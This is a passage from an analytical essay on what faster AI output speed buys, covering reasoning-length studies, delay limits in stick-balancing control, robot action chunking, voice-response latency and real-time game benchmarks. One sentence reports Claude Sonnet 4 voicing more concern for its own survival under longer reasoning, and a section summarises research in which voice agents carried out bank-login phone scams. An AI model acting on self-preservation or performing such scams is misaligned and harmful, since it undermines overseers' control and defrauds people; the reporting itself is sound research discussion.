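Assuming one lookup per step is a simplification, but the experiments fit it fairly well. On graphs with junctions and dead ends, a small model trained to write only the shortest path succeeded about as often as random turns would, which at five junctions is once in 768 attempts. At least one of fourteen copies would succeed less than 2% of the time. A model trained to search and backtrack solved these graphs every time, using one longer chain. The two models have different weights, but cutting the second model's reasoning short had a similar effect. Three existing open models of about 32 billion weights needed roughly a thousand tokens of reasoning to do better than guessing, and voting became useful only after that.

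Ordinary parallel computers can solve this connection problem quickly, so it isn't inherently serial in Liu and colleagues' sense. The copies fail because each works alone until the vote. If they could share partial results, a faster model would have less of an advantage.

There are two common ways to combine separate attempts. In majority voting, the most frequent answer wins. This works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 30% of attempts are right but 40% make the same mistake, adding voters only makes the mistake more certain to win. In best-of-*n*, a scorer picks one of *n* attempts. With a perfect scorer, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

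1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *p* is the chance for each. At *p* = 10%, fourteen copies raise it to 77%. If the deadline is so short that *p* is zero, it stays at zero. An imperfect scorer causes a further problem, which Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, describe. More attempts also mean more chances for a wrong answer that happens to fool the scorer, so accuracy can fall as *n* rises.

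In most direct comparisons on reasoning tasks, one long chain of reasoning does better than voting among several shorter ones. *L1* (2025) compared the two at the same total number of tokens, which is the fair way to compare one fast copy with fourteen slow ones. Voting was almost always worse, though in some cases it still added more than 10% to a model's accuracy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on long tasks that require many correct steps in a row. Voting helped only slightly, while reasoning with the same number of tokens helped a lot.

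The evidence is mixed, however. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* itself notes that other researchers have found voting highly competitive in mathematics. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reviews experiments in which longer chains of reasoning did so poorly that the experimenters preferred voting that also accounts for each answer's length. These results may differ partly because researchers lengthen the reasoning in different ways. *L1* trained its models to use a given length well, whereas a cruder method stops a model from finishing and inserts the word "Wait".

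The kind of task matters too. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most on the academic and medical questions, where a model just gives an answer. They helped least when an agent has to change files or run programs and build on the results. (Whether research as a whole needs speed more than copies is a separate matter, since much of it is waiting for experiments.)

### When more reasoning stops helping

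MIRI found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens for models from every period it examined, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* describes the same pattern on an older set of puzzles. AISI saw no plateau on its simulated cyberattacks, even at 100 million tokens. Both findings can be right, because an agent attacking a network can test each idea and learn from the failure, while a model answering a medical question gets no such feedback. AISI has also found that newer models keep gaining from extra tokens at budgets where older models gain little, so a plateau measured on last year's models may not apply to current ones.

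Some problems remain too hard for models at any length of reasoning that researchers have tried. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the easiest logic puzzles and 5.7% of the hardest, even though models typically wrote several times as much on the hard ones. The extra tokens may still have helped, since nobody knows how GPT-5 would have done on the hard puzzles with fewer. But the result suggests that 14 times the speed would not be enough for a model to solve problems far beyond its ability.

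More reasoning can even make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models by telling them something like "you have an apple and an orange", adding irrelevant mathematical remarks, and asking how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. It tended to notice the simple answer and then return to the distractions. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distracting remarks, while OpenAI's o3 was steadier.

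The R1 result is weaker evidence than it looks. Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter with the longer ones, but a model may write more because it is already confused. The drop did not appear when they instead asked R1 to reason for longer. Results for o3-mini, another OpenAI model, also depended on the method. Its accuracy on logic puzzles rose when they asked for more reasoning, although its longest answers to a given puzzle were the least accurate. The Opus 4 result is more convincing because it appeared under both methods. However, the tasks were designed to cause errors, and longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic tests.

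An operator who knows that longer reasoning hurts accuracy can tell a fast model to stop early. An operator who doesn't know this may let the model reason for the whole minute, because it can now fit more reasoning into that time, and get worse answers. Longer reasoning may affect more than accuracy. Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own survival when it reasoned for longer.

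A model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once, sets another limit because its reasoning uses up that space. A context of one million tokens fills in about 22 minutes at 750 tokens per second and about five hours at 54 tokens per second, though both take longer in practice because generation usually slows down as the text grows. Once the context is full, the software has to discard or summarize earlier work. At these speeds, a fast copy with a whole day to think would go through its context about 65 times, and a slow one nearly five times.

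How well a system preserves a model's earlier work can matter more than how much the model thinks. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high on the puzzle games when the software kept its earlier reasoning and summarized long histories. The model's context was limited to 175,000 tokens, which Ultrafast would fill in about four minutes. With similar help, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort level, including no reasoning, so extra reasoning could add almost nothing on that test.

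All these gains from speed depend on a deadline that stops the slow copy before it finishes, since otherwise it reaches the same answer later. In *SubTokenTest* (2026), which tests whether models can work with the individual letters inside tokens, accuracy levelled off at around 1,000 tokens and fell beyond about 2,000. The slow copy writes 1,000 tokens in 19 seconds, so the fast copy could do better only if answers were due sooner than that. On a problem that benefits from a million tokens of reasoning, the fast copy would have an advantage under any deadline shorter than five hours.

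## Which physical and spoken tasks fail below a certain speed?

In the examples so far, a model has to answer one question by one deadline. A model that controls a robot has to meet a new deadline many times per second, because the robot and everything around it keep moving while the model computes. An action that was right when the model started may be wrong by the time the model finishes, and may even make things worse.

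### Why late corrections backfire

Feedback control means measuring something, comparing it with a target, acting to reduce the difference, and measuring again. Someone adjusting a shower is a feedback controller. If the water takes ten seconds to travel from the tap to the shower head, an impatient person turns up the heat, feels no change, turns it up more, and then gets water that is far too hot. Turning it down leads to the same mistake in the other direction. A patient person can get it right by making small changes and waiting, because the water stays at the same temperature in the meantime.

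Waiting doesn't work for a stick balanced on a fingertip, because the stick falls faster the further it leans. If φ is the angle of lean, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *L* the length of a uniform stick, then for small angles

φ″ = *a*φ − correction, where *a* = 3*g*/(2*L*).

Without correction, the lean soon grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 1/*p* seconds, where *p* = √*a* is the rate at which the stick diverges from upright. This interval is 0.26 seconds for a one-metre stick and 0.13 seconds for a 25-centimetre one, so shorter sticks are harder to balance. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) suggests checking this at home with an extendable pointer.

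### The shortest stick

Suppose the controller pushes in proportion to the stick's angle and the speed at which it is tipping, but sees both as they were τ seconds ago. It can use the old speed to estimate the present angle, as φ(*t* − τ) + τφ′(*t* − τ). If it pushes just hard enough to cancel gravity at that estimated angle, the stick follows

φ″(*t*) = *a*φ(*t*) − *a*[φ(*t* − τ) + τφ′(*t* − τ)].

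The estimate is too low by about ½τ²φ″, because the stick has been speeding up in the meantime. The error in the push is *a* times as large, which leaves

φ″ ≈ (*a*τ²/2) φ″.

The acceleration that the controller fails to see therefore comes back as new acceleration, multiplied by *a*τ²/2. As long as that factor is below one, the controller can push slightly harder and bring the stick back. Once it reaches one, the controller's own blind spot is enough to keep the stick accelerating. Setting *a*τ² = 2 gives the shortest stick that this kind of feedback can hold:

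*L* = 3*g*τ²/4.

This derivation is only a sketch, but *Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) gives the same limit from a full stability analysis. With a human delay of 0.23 seconds, the shortest stick that can be balanced is 0.39 metres long. This minimum length is proportional to the square of the delay, so halving the delay allows a stick a quarter as long.

Nobody would use a large language model to balance a stick, but the formula gives an idea of what its speed would be worth. Suppose each correction is a 20-token reply, and the camera, network and prompt processing add a fixed 0.2 seconds. At the two speeds of GPT-5.6 Sol, and at an unlimited speed, the limits are:

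| Output speed | Total delay | Shortest stick |
|---|---|---|
| 54 tokens/s | 0.57 s | 2.4 m |
| 750 tokens/s | 0.23 s | 0.38 m |
| Unlimited | 0.20 s | 0.29 m |

Balancing a one-metre stick requires about 119 tokens per second. The slow copy would drop the stick however well it understood physics, while the fast copy could balance it. Above 750 tokens per second, more output speed helps very little because the fixed overhead accounts for most of the delay. Doubling the speed from there would reduce the length of the shortest stick the model could balance by only four centimetres. Halving the overhead would reduce that length to 12 centimetres.

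The formula assumes perfectly chosen pushes. In one calculation by Kovacs and colleagues, for a delay of about 0.3 seconds, the limit rises from 0.71 metres with perfect pushes to 1.67 metres if the response to the angle may be off by 10%. The same factor would raise the limits for the two copies to about 5.6 and 0.9 metres.

Kovacs and colleagues also tested the formula on 27 people, who balanced a simulated stick on a screen by moving a mouse. The equipment had a delay of 122 milliseconds, and the experimenters added more in steps of 50 milliseconds. The shortest stick people could balance grew with the square of the total delay, as the formula predicts. It was longer than the ideal limit. Errors of up to 14% in responding to the angle, or up to 40% in responding to its speed, would explain the difference.

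### Can prediction replace speed?

Experts can balance sticks shorter than the formula's minimum. Milton, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *Control at stability's edge minimizes energetic costs*, found that seated experts with a delay of 0.23 seconds could balance a 32-centimetre stick for four minutes, although the minimum for that delay is 39 centimetres. The paper attributes this to the experts predicting where the stick is now instead of reacting to where it was.

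A predictor starts with its last reading, adds the pushes made since, and uses the laws of motion to estimate the present state. According to Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023), in *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, a perfect predictor would cancel the delay. There would then be no sharp limit on minimum stick length, and a model with a half-second delay could in principle balance a pencil. But Nagy and colleagues add that perfect prediction is impossible in practice, because senses, internal models and muscles all make errors. In *Stabilization of a Cart Inverted Pendulum* (2019), a simulated controller with 25% uncertainty in its estimates reproduced the human limit of 32 centimetres. With 20% uncertainty, it could have balanced a stick of 26 centimetres.

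The delay still matters because prediction magnifies mistakes. If the last reading was slightly wrong, the predicted fall starts from the wrong place, and over τ seconds the error grows by a factor of about *e*^(*p*τ). Leong and Doyle prove that no controller in the standard linear model can avoid this cost. Whatever its design, there is some frequency at which it amplifies errors of measurement by at least *e*^(*p*τ). With the same three delays as before, the smallest possible worst-case amplification is:

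| Stick | 54 tokens/s | 750 tokens/s | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 4.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 m | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 30 cm | 54 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 10 cm | about 1,000 | 16 | 11 |

With a one-metre stick, a measurement error of one millimetre can make the slow copy's stick sway by at least 9 millimetres, which is tolerable. With a 10-centimetre stick, the same error would call for a sway of a metre, so the stick falls. (These figures are for a controller that watches the upper third of the stick. Watching a lower point makes the amplification worse.)

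A slow controller with a good model of the world can do some tasks that would otherwise require a fast one, by predicting what will happen between sensor readings. This works best when the system it controls diverges slowly, the sensors are accurate and nothing unexpected happens. Prediction can't help with a gust of wind that arrives after the latest reading.

Engineers already rely on controllers that react faster than people. In his lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) observes that most of the dangerous uses of automatic control involve unstable systems that diverge too quickly for manual control. Controllers can stabilize these systems when a human operator can't, though they may need only a short formula to do it. Stein also warns that bad control in these uses can have dire consequences for property, the environment and human life. Systems fast enough to need these controllers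 are also too fast for an operator to take over by hand if the control fails.

### Acting more often on old information

A slow model reacts late and acts rarely. A single copy that needs 0.57 seconds per reply also holds each command for another 0.57 seconds until the next is ready, so its commands are based on information that is on average 0.86 seconds old. The stick formula leaves out this holding time because it assumes that the controller updates its push continuously.

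Running more copies of a model can solve the second problem. In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) start several copies at staggered times, so that one finishes at every step of the environment. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the time each takes. To act 60 times per second, an operator would need 35 copies with a delay of 0.57 seconds, or 14 with a delay of 0.23 seconds. But each action still reflects the situation when its copy started. With the 0.57-second delay, 35 copies might balance a 2.4-metre stick, but they couldn't balance a one-metre stick without predicting its motion.

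Riemer and colleagues split the reward that a real-time agent loses, compared with perfect play, into three parts. It loses some while it is still learning, some when it fails to act, and some because its actions come late. Enough staggered copies remove the second part. The third depends on how predictable the environment is. In the worst case it grows with

1 − *q*ᵏ,

where *k* is the number of steps that pass during the computation and *q* is the chance of the likeliest next state in the least predictable situation. At 60 steps per second, a delay of 0.57 seconds is about 34 steps and one of 0.23 seconds about 14. If *q* is 99%, the slow model's action meets the expected situation 71% of the time, and the fast model's 87%. If *q* is 90%, the figures are 3% and 23%. In a completely predictable world *q* is 1, and the delay costs nothing.

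The experiments used game-playing networks with between one million and one billion weights, which choose one button press at a time and generate no text. In Tetris, where a late move is useless because the piece has already landed, single copies did no better than random play. Staggered copies did much better, even at a billion weights. In two Atari games, the results depended on how predictable the game was. The delayed networks had great difficulty matching human players at Boxing, where the opponent moves quite randomly, but Krull is predictable enough that they beat human players despite a large delay.

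### Robots that plan a second ahead

Many current robots use a vision-language-action model, a large model that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs movements. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, tested one called π0.5 on a two-armed robot. The robot needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, but the model takes 76 milliseconds to run, plus 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay. A different model with seven billion weights took 321 milliseconds even after its developers optimized it for speed. According to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), finishing the computation within a single control step is "practically unattainable".

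The usual remedy is action chunking, in which the model outputs a sequence of movements each time it runs. For π0.5, one chunk has 50 movements, enough for one second. The robot ordinarily carries out the first 25, stops, takes a new picture and waits for the next chunk. This gives it commands to follow most of the time, but it reacts late. If a cup starts to slip just after the picture, the robot may not respond for nearly 0.7 seconds, because it has to finish computing the current chunk, carry out 25 movements and compute the next one.

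Black and colleagues developed a method, real-time chunking, that removes the pauses.

1. While the robot is carrying out one chunk, the model takes a new picture and starts computing the next.
2. The software estimates how many of the old movements the robot will make before the new chunk is ready, say six, and fixes those in the new chunk.
3. The model fills in the rest so that they follow on smoothly. It stays close to the old plan at first and has more freedom further ahead.
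4. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

Without the second and third steps, the old plan might go over an obstacle and the new one under it, and the robot would jerk from one to the other mid-movement.

Black and colleagues tested the method on six household and technical tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding shirts. When they added 200 milliseconds of delay, they saw no loss in how much the robot got done per minute. The ordinary procedure got steadily worse as delay increased, and two methods that average overlapping plans shook the arms so badly that they triggered the robot's safety stop. Each method had only ten trials per task, but the differences under added delay were statistically significant. All three authors worked for the company that makes π0.5.

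Running the model faster would therefore have helped little on these tasks, at least once the robot used the new method. One reason is that a shirt stays where it is while the robot computes its next movement. In simulated throwing, catching and balancing tasks, however, real-time chunking did better the more often it replanned, because random disturbances kept pushing the movements off course. It still can't use information that arrives after the model has started computing, so the next chunk may not fit the conditions in which the robot executes it. *FutureRTC* (2026) aims to reduce this mismatch by anticipating those conditions.

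For models like π0.5, the important measure of speed is the time from the picture to the first new movement. Tokens per second means little because π0.5 starts with random numbers and refines a whole chunk of movements in five passes, somewhat as a diffusion model does with text.

### Slow planners with fast controllers

A robot can also divide the work between a large model that thinks slowly and smaller ones that react quickly. The robot maker Figure, in *Helix*, describes the underlying trade-off: large vision-language models are general but slow, and the controllers robots used before were fast but narrow. Three recent designs divide the work like this:

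| Robot system | Planning | Movement | Fastest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NebulaVLA | about 10 times/s | about 20 times/s | none listed |
| WB-WAM | about once per second | tracks planned motion 50 times/s | motor commands 500 times/s |
| Helix 02 | slow, no rate given | joint targets 200 times/s | balance and contact 1,000 times/s |

The figures come from *NebulaVLA* (2026), *WB-WAM* (2026) and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. WB-WAM, which controls a humanoid robot, predicts 32 movements at a time, carries out the first 20 in one second, and then takes a new observation. If someone pushes the robot during that second, the layer that runs 50 times per second has to respond.

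These robots react quickly because of a new architecture, in which a separate, smaller model keeps the robot upright and the large model runs no faster than before. *Leap-VLA* (2026) argues that reacting to contact and moving objects takes 20 to 50 updates per second, but that running the large model, with its billions of weights, that often would waste most of its computation, because the meaning of the scene usually doesn't change between updates. The paper's design lets the large model reason in text between updates without delaying the robot's movements.

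This weakens the claim that a faster large model would give robots new physical abilities, since a small model can often supply the speed more cheaply. But the small model only handles what its training covers, so a faster large model still adds an ability when a situation requires both broad understanding and a quick reaction. Suppose a robot walks at 1.5 metres per second towards a puddle that only the large model can recognize as dangerous. It moves 86 centimetres before reacting if the delay is 0.57 seconds, and 34 centimetres if the delay is 0.23 seconds. If the puddle comes into view half a metre ahead, only the robot with the shorter delay can stop in time, ignoring braking distance.

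### How quickly do people expect an answer?

Conversation also has a deadline, though a softer one. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009) measured how quickly people answered yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The average gap between question and answer was about 200 milliseconds, ranging from almost zero in Japanese to just under half a second in Danish.

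People can't think of an answer in the short gap between speakers. Preparing even a single word takes at least 600 milliseconds, according to *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015). Like the expert with the short stick, listeners make up for their slow reactions by predicting. They guess how a sentence will end and prepare their reply while the other person is still talking.

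Even ordinary models generate text fast enough for conversation once a reply has begun. A person speaking 150 words per minute produces about 3.3 tokens per second, and GPT-5.6 Sol generates 16 times as many at its Standard speed. The difficulty is the delay before the first word. OpenAI's announcement *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) reported that the company's earlier voice mode had an average delay of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. That system used one model to turn speech into text, a second to write a reply, and a third to read it aloud. GPT-4o, which takes in and produces sound directly, answered in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at best.

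GPT-4o's delay was 17 times shorter than GPT-4's, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because GPT-4o also had a new architecture and gained abilities unrelated to speed. In GPT-4's older chain of models, the middle model received only a transcript, so it couldn't detect tone of voice or background noise, and it couldn't laugh or sing. Moshi, an open voice model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, went further by listening and speaking at the same time. Kyutai reported a delay of about 200 milliseconds in practice. A model that listens continuously can handle interruptions, which a turn-based system can't do well at any output speed.

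Running the same model faster helps most when it has to reason before it speaks. If it generates 500 reasoning tokens before each reply, the silence lasts more than nine seconds at 54 tokens per second and about 0.7 seconds at 750, before any other delays. On the phone, most callers would ask whether anyone was still there after nine seconds, but would take 0.7 seconds as a brief pause for thought. If the caller will wait only one second, and other delays take up 0.2 seconds, the model can generate 43 tokens before it has to start talking at the slower speed and 600 at the faster one. Six hundred tokens may be enough to check a sum or notice a contradiction in what the caller has said.

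### Fraud by live voice

A fraudster who imitates a relative or a manager on the phone has to answer unexpected questions without suspicious pauses. A system with a five-second delay would probably fail at this, so faster voice models could make a new kind of automated fraud practical. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents Can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) built agents from GPT-4o and a web browser and had them attempt common telephone scams, such as persuading someone to reveal a bank login and then moving the money. The agents succeeded in about a third of attempts. However, the researchers played the victims and acted as if they believed the caller, so the experiment tested whether an agent could carry out the steps of a scam and provides little evidence about whether it could convince anyone.

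Fraud with cloned voices doesn't always require a fast language model. In 2025 the security firm NCC Group demonstrated live voice conversion, in which a human caller talks and software changes the voice. Only the conversion has to be fast, because a person supplies the answers. Some deceptions don't need fast conversion either. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with people who appeared to be senior colleagues. Police said the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance. The fraudsters didn't have to generate replies in real time because they gave the victim little chance to ask questions.

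A fast model's main advantage over these methods would be scale, since it could hold thousands of conversations at once without a human caller for each. That requires many copies as well as speed. An experimenter could measure how much speed contributes by adding different delays to the same voice model and counting how many listeners become suspicious at each. The result probably depends on the listener and the story. For example, a caller who claims to be on a bad line can explain away a two-second pause.

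## How do language models perform when the world does not wait for them?

Most language models that play games do so with the game paused while they compute, according to *AutoPILOT* (2026), which describes software for playing in real time. Taking ten minutes over a move instead of a second then has no effect on the score. To measure the effect of the delay, researchers run the same model on the same task twice, once with a paused clock and once with a live clock, where the game keeps changing while the model thinks.

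### Counting time in tokens

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three small games for this purpose, which they call Real-Time Reasoning Gym. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it steers a growing snake towards apples that disappear after a while. In Overcooked, it makes soup with a scripted partner. The model reads a text description of the game, and each step works like this:

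1. The game shows its current state, and the model starts generating.
2. After a fixed number of tokens, the game moves on by one step, whether or not the model has finished.
3. If the model has chosen an action, the game carries it out. If not, the player keeps moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and stands still in Overcooked.

Measuring time in tokens makes the results independent of the chips and the network. If a model generates *r* tokens per second and the environment changes every *T* seconds, then

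tokens per step = *r* × *T*.

The fewer tokens a model can generate per game step, the more time pressure it is under. Doubling the model's output speed has the same effect as halving the game's speed.

The model in the main experiment was R1, DeepSeek's open reasoning model. It reasoned for as long as it liked about the state it had last seen and then wrote out a series of moves. Wen and colleagues ran each setting 32 times and scaled the scores so that 1 is the best result in any run. At medium difficulty, R1 scored:

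| Tokens per step | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 16,000 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 8,000 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The table shows how R1 performs as the game speeds up. Read from bottom to top, it also shows what R1 would gain from running faster in a game with a fixed pace. Running eight times as fast raises its average from 0.05 to 0.92, with the same weights and prompts.

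Most of that gain comes from a single doubling, from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens per step. This looks like a real threshold rather than an artefact of scoring, because the scores give credit for partial progress and have no pass mark. R1 fails at the lower allowances because the game has changed by the time it finishes its plan. In one run of Snake, the snake kept moving while R1 was reasoning, and the outdated plan steered it into a wall.

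The same thing happened with other models. DeepSeek V3.2's average score fell from 0.81 to almost zero over the same range, on harder versions of the games, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score in Freeway fell from 0.93 to 0.05.

### What output speed would that take?

The allowances in these experiments are very generous in clock time. At the two speeds of GPT-5.6 Sol, they come to:

| Tokens per step | Time at 54 tokens/s | Time at 750 tokens/s | Speed needed for a step of 0.3 s |
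|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 74 s | 5.3 s | 13,000 tokens/s |
| 8,000 | 2.5 min | 11 s | 27,000 tokens/s |
| 16,000 | 4.9 min | 21 s | 53,000 tokens/s |
| 32,000 | 9.9 min | 43 s | 107,000 tokens/s |

Wen and colleagues repeated the test in real time, with the games advancing one step every six minutes and DeepSeek's service generating about 21 tokens per second. R1 still scored only 0.12 in Freeway, 0.04 in Snake and zero in Overcooked.

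A step of 0.3 seconds is closer to the pace of an ordinary arcade game. To use even 4,000 tokens per step, R1 would have to generate about 13,000 tokens per second, and it mostly fails with that few. The Taalas chip is faster than that, but only when running a much smaller model. R1 plays well with 32,000 tokens per step, which would require more than 140 times the top speed of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast.

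These figures apply to a model that writes a lot before each move, so one that writes less could keep up at a much lower speed. But they leave out prompt processing and network delays, which would raise the speed needed.

### Games at their own pace

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a real clock and more natural speeds. Its test, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The snake, for example, moves 1.5 times per second, and the model's last command stays in force until the next one arrives. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress through the game.

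Pan and colleagues compared two models on six games. GPT-6.1 Sol took 19 seconds on average to respond, while Jev, a decision model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text, took half a second. When the games paused while the models responded, GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of the six and averaged 43.9 to Jev's 28.3. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.51 and Jev scored 13.51.

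Jev and GPT-6.1 Sol have different weights and training, so the gap between their live scores doesn't establish how much either would gain from speed, or that speed matters more than ability. GPT-6.1 Sol's drop from 43.9 to 1.51 is better evidence, because the only difference was whether the world waited for the model. It suggests that GPT-6.1 Sol with no delay would score about three times as much as Jev does now.

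Pan and colleagues also ran the games at up to twice their normal pace, which is much like slowing the model down. Jev's average fell to 10.9 at 1.5 times the pace and 6.6 at twice the pace, so halving Jev's speed would roughly halve its score. GPT-6.1 Sol's average stayed at about 1.5 throughout, because it was already far too slow. Its typical response in Snake took 14 seconds, during which the snake makes 21 moves. The Ultrafast version, at up to eight times the speed, would at best cut this to 1.8 seconds, or between two and three moves. I expect this would help a little in Snake, but far less than pausing the game.

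A quick response is also not enough by itself. All ten decision models that Pan and colleagues tested responded in under a second on average, but their scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62, the best score of any model without further help. *Orak* (2025) reports a similar result for the strategy game StarCraft. Three models played perfectly at the easy level when the game paused while they responded, but only GPT-4o still did so in real time. GPT-4o mini did worse, although it took 20 seconds per step and GPT-4o took 27.

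### Do the strongest models have the same problem?

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) provides the clearest test of a leading model because it includes a setting between live and paused. The model sees screenshots of 100 small games and plays them with a mouse and keyboard. In one game, it has to type a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, passed 9% of the games live, 57% when they ran 64 times slower, and 75% when they were paused.

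Slowing a game by a factor of 64 gives Astra as much time as making its whole response 64 times faster, including the processing of each screenshot. Ultrafast provides a much smaller speedup. Longer reasoning barely helped in the live games, where going from low effort to the highest raised the pass rate by one percentage point, compared with eight points on versions that didn't require quick reactions. Astra also failed a quarter of the games even when they were paused, and more speed would not fix those failures.

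*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a different test despite the name, uses 50 tasks, including bidding in an auction and buying tickets before they sell out. Besides a paused clock and a real one, it uses a third clock that advances one second for every 64 tokens and ignores all other delays. Claude Opus 5 at high effort completed 70% of the tasks with the paused clock, 30% with the token clock and 14% with the real one. Of the 56 percentage points it lost between the paused and real clocks, it would therefore still lose about 40 on a service that generated 64 tokens per second with no other delay.

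Agents that work with ordinary apps can run into the same trouble. *Gaia2* (2026) includes time-sensitive tasks. Its underlying software, which *ARE* (2025) describes, pauses the simulated clock while the model generates, then advances it by the time the model took. Running the tasks without that advance shows how the model would do if it responded instantly.

| Test | Model | Paused or instant | Live |
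|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, score out of 100 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 43.9 | 1.5 |
| Pan and colleagues, score out of 100 | Jev | 28.3 | 13.5 |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 9% |
| Tang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 14% |
| Tang and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 24% |
| *Gaia2* | GPT-5, high effort | 34.4% | 0% |
| *Gaia2* | Claude 4 Sonnet | 26.7% | 8.1% |

Each row compares a model with itself, so the differences come from time. These differences probably exaggerate how much time matters in general, because the designers of these tests looked for tasks in which delay hurts performance, while real life offers many ways to pause or slow things down. Aggarwal and Welleck had AI agents search each game for ways around the time pressure, such as a brake that stops the moving parts, and sent the game back for repair if the agents found one.

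Tang and colleagues also had 27 people try their tasks. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best model. On the web tasks, people succeeded only 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra, apparently because people needed longer to read and understand unfamiliar rules. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the models every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. These models are therefore too slow to react like a person, but they can already outperform people on timed tasks that require a lot of reading.

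### Thinking and acting at the same time

A model can also handle real-time tasks without running faster. Wen and colleagues propose AgileThinker, a system that uses two models at once. R1 plans without interruption, while DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason at length, has to choose a move before each step ends. V3 receives the latest state of the game and whatever R1 has written so far, even if R1 hasn't finished reasoning.

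At 4,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for R1 alone and 0.39 for V3 alone. The extra tokens generated by running two models seem to explain little of the gain. When Wen and colleagues made the two take turns, so that together they generated no more tokens than one model would, the average at 8,000 tokens per step fell only from 0.77 to 0.72. R1 alone scored 0.11 at that setting. With 32,000 tokens per step, R1 alone did slightly better than AgileThinker, so a fast enough model wouldn't need the second one.

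*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar division of labour in simulated fires, floods and windstorms, where an agent has to rescue objects before they are ruined. The simulation advances 30 frames for each second of the model's delay, during which the agent stands still and the disaster continues. The score is the share of the objects' total value that the agent saves.

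When the clock was paused while models responded, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the best, with an average of 0.49. When its 13-second delay counted, its average fell to 0.07. GPT-3.5, a much older and weaker model, took only 2.5 seconds, so its average fell less, from 0.37 to 0.25. That was the best result among the plain language models when delays counted.

Zheng and colleagues' system, RRARA, has a language model list several objects to fetch in order, so the agent can act without consulting the model at every step. A second process checks in the background whether the current target still makes sense. RRARA scored 0.44, close to the 0.48 that GPT-5 scored with the clock paused. Training accounts for part of this result. RRARA uses a version of GPT-3.5 trained on 1,000 examples from GPT-5, and this training alone raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.25 to 0.35.

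### Doing the slow thinking beforehand

A slow model can also do its thinking before the clock starts. In Pan and colleagues' method, TORSI, GPT-6.1 Sol acts as a teacher for Jev:

1. Jev plays some practice games live, and the teacher studies where it went wrong.
2. The teacher goes back to saved points in those games and tries out other moves with the game paused or slowed.
3. The teacher writes short instructions, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again, and Jev tries them at full speed.
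4. Jev keeps the new instructions only if they raise its score on a separate set of games.

Two rounds of this raised Jev's average on the final test games from 13.51 to 24.19, with no help from the teacher during play and no change to Jev's weights. Instructions that the teacher wrote without practice, only from reading about Jev's failures, did not improve Jev's performance. The finished instructions also helped other models. StartLux 4B, another decision model, went from 12.22 to 25.05, though about four fifths of its gain came from one game.

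GPT-6 Astra did something similar when Aggarwal and Welleck let it run code. It wrote scripts that monitored the screen and clicked on its behalf, and its live pass rate rose from 9% to 31%. In the game with the moving keyboard, its script found the keys by matching images and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, though the model's own responses were as slow as before. Writing scripts works best when a simple rule can solve the problem. R1 also wrote programs to play Wen and colleagues' games. These did well in Freeway, where a program can search through the possible moves, but in Snake and Overcooked they did worse than R1's directly written plans when there was plenty of time.

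### Training a model to keep up

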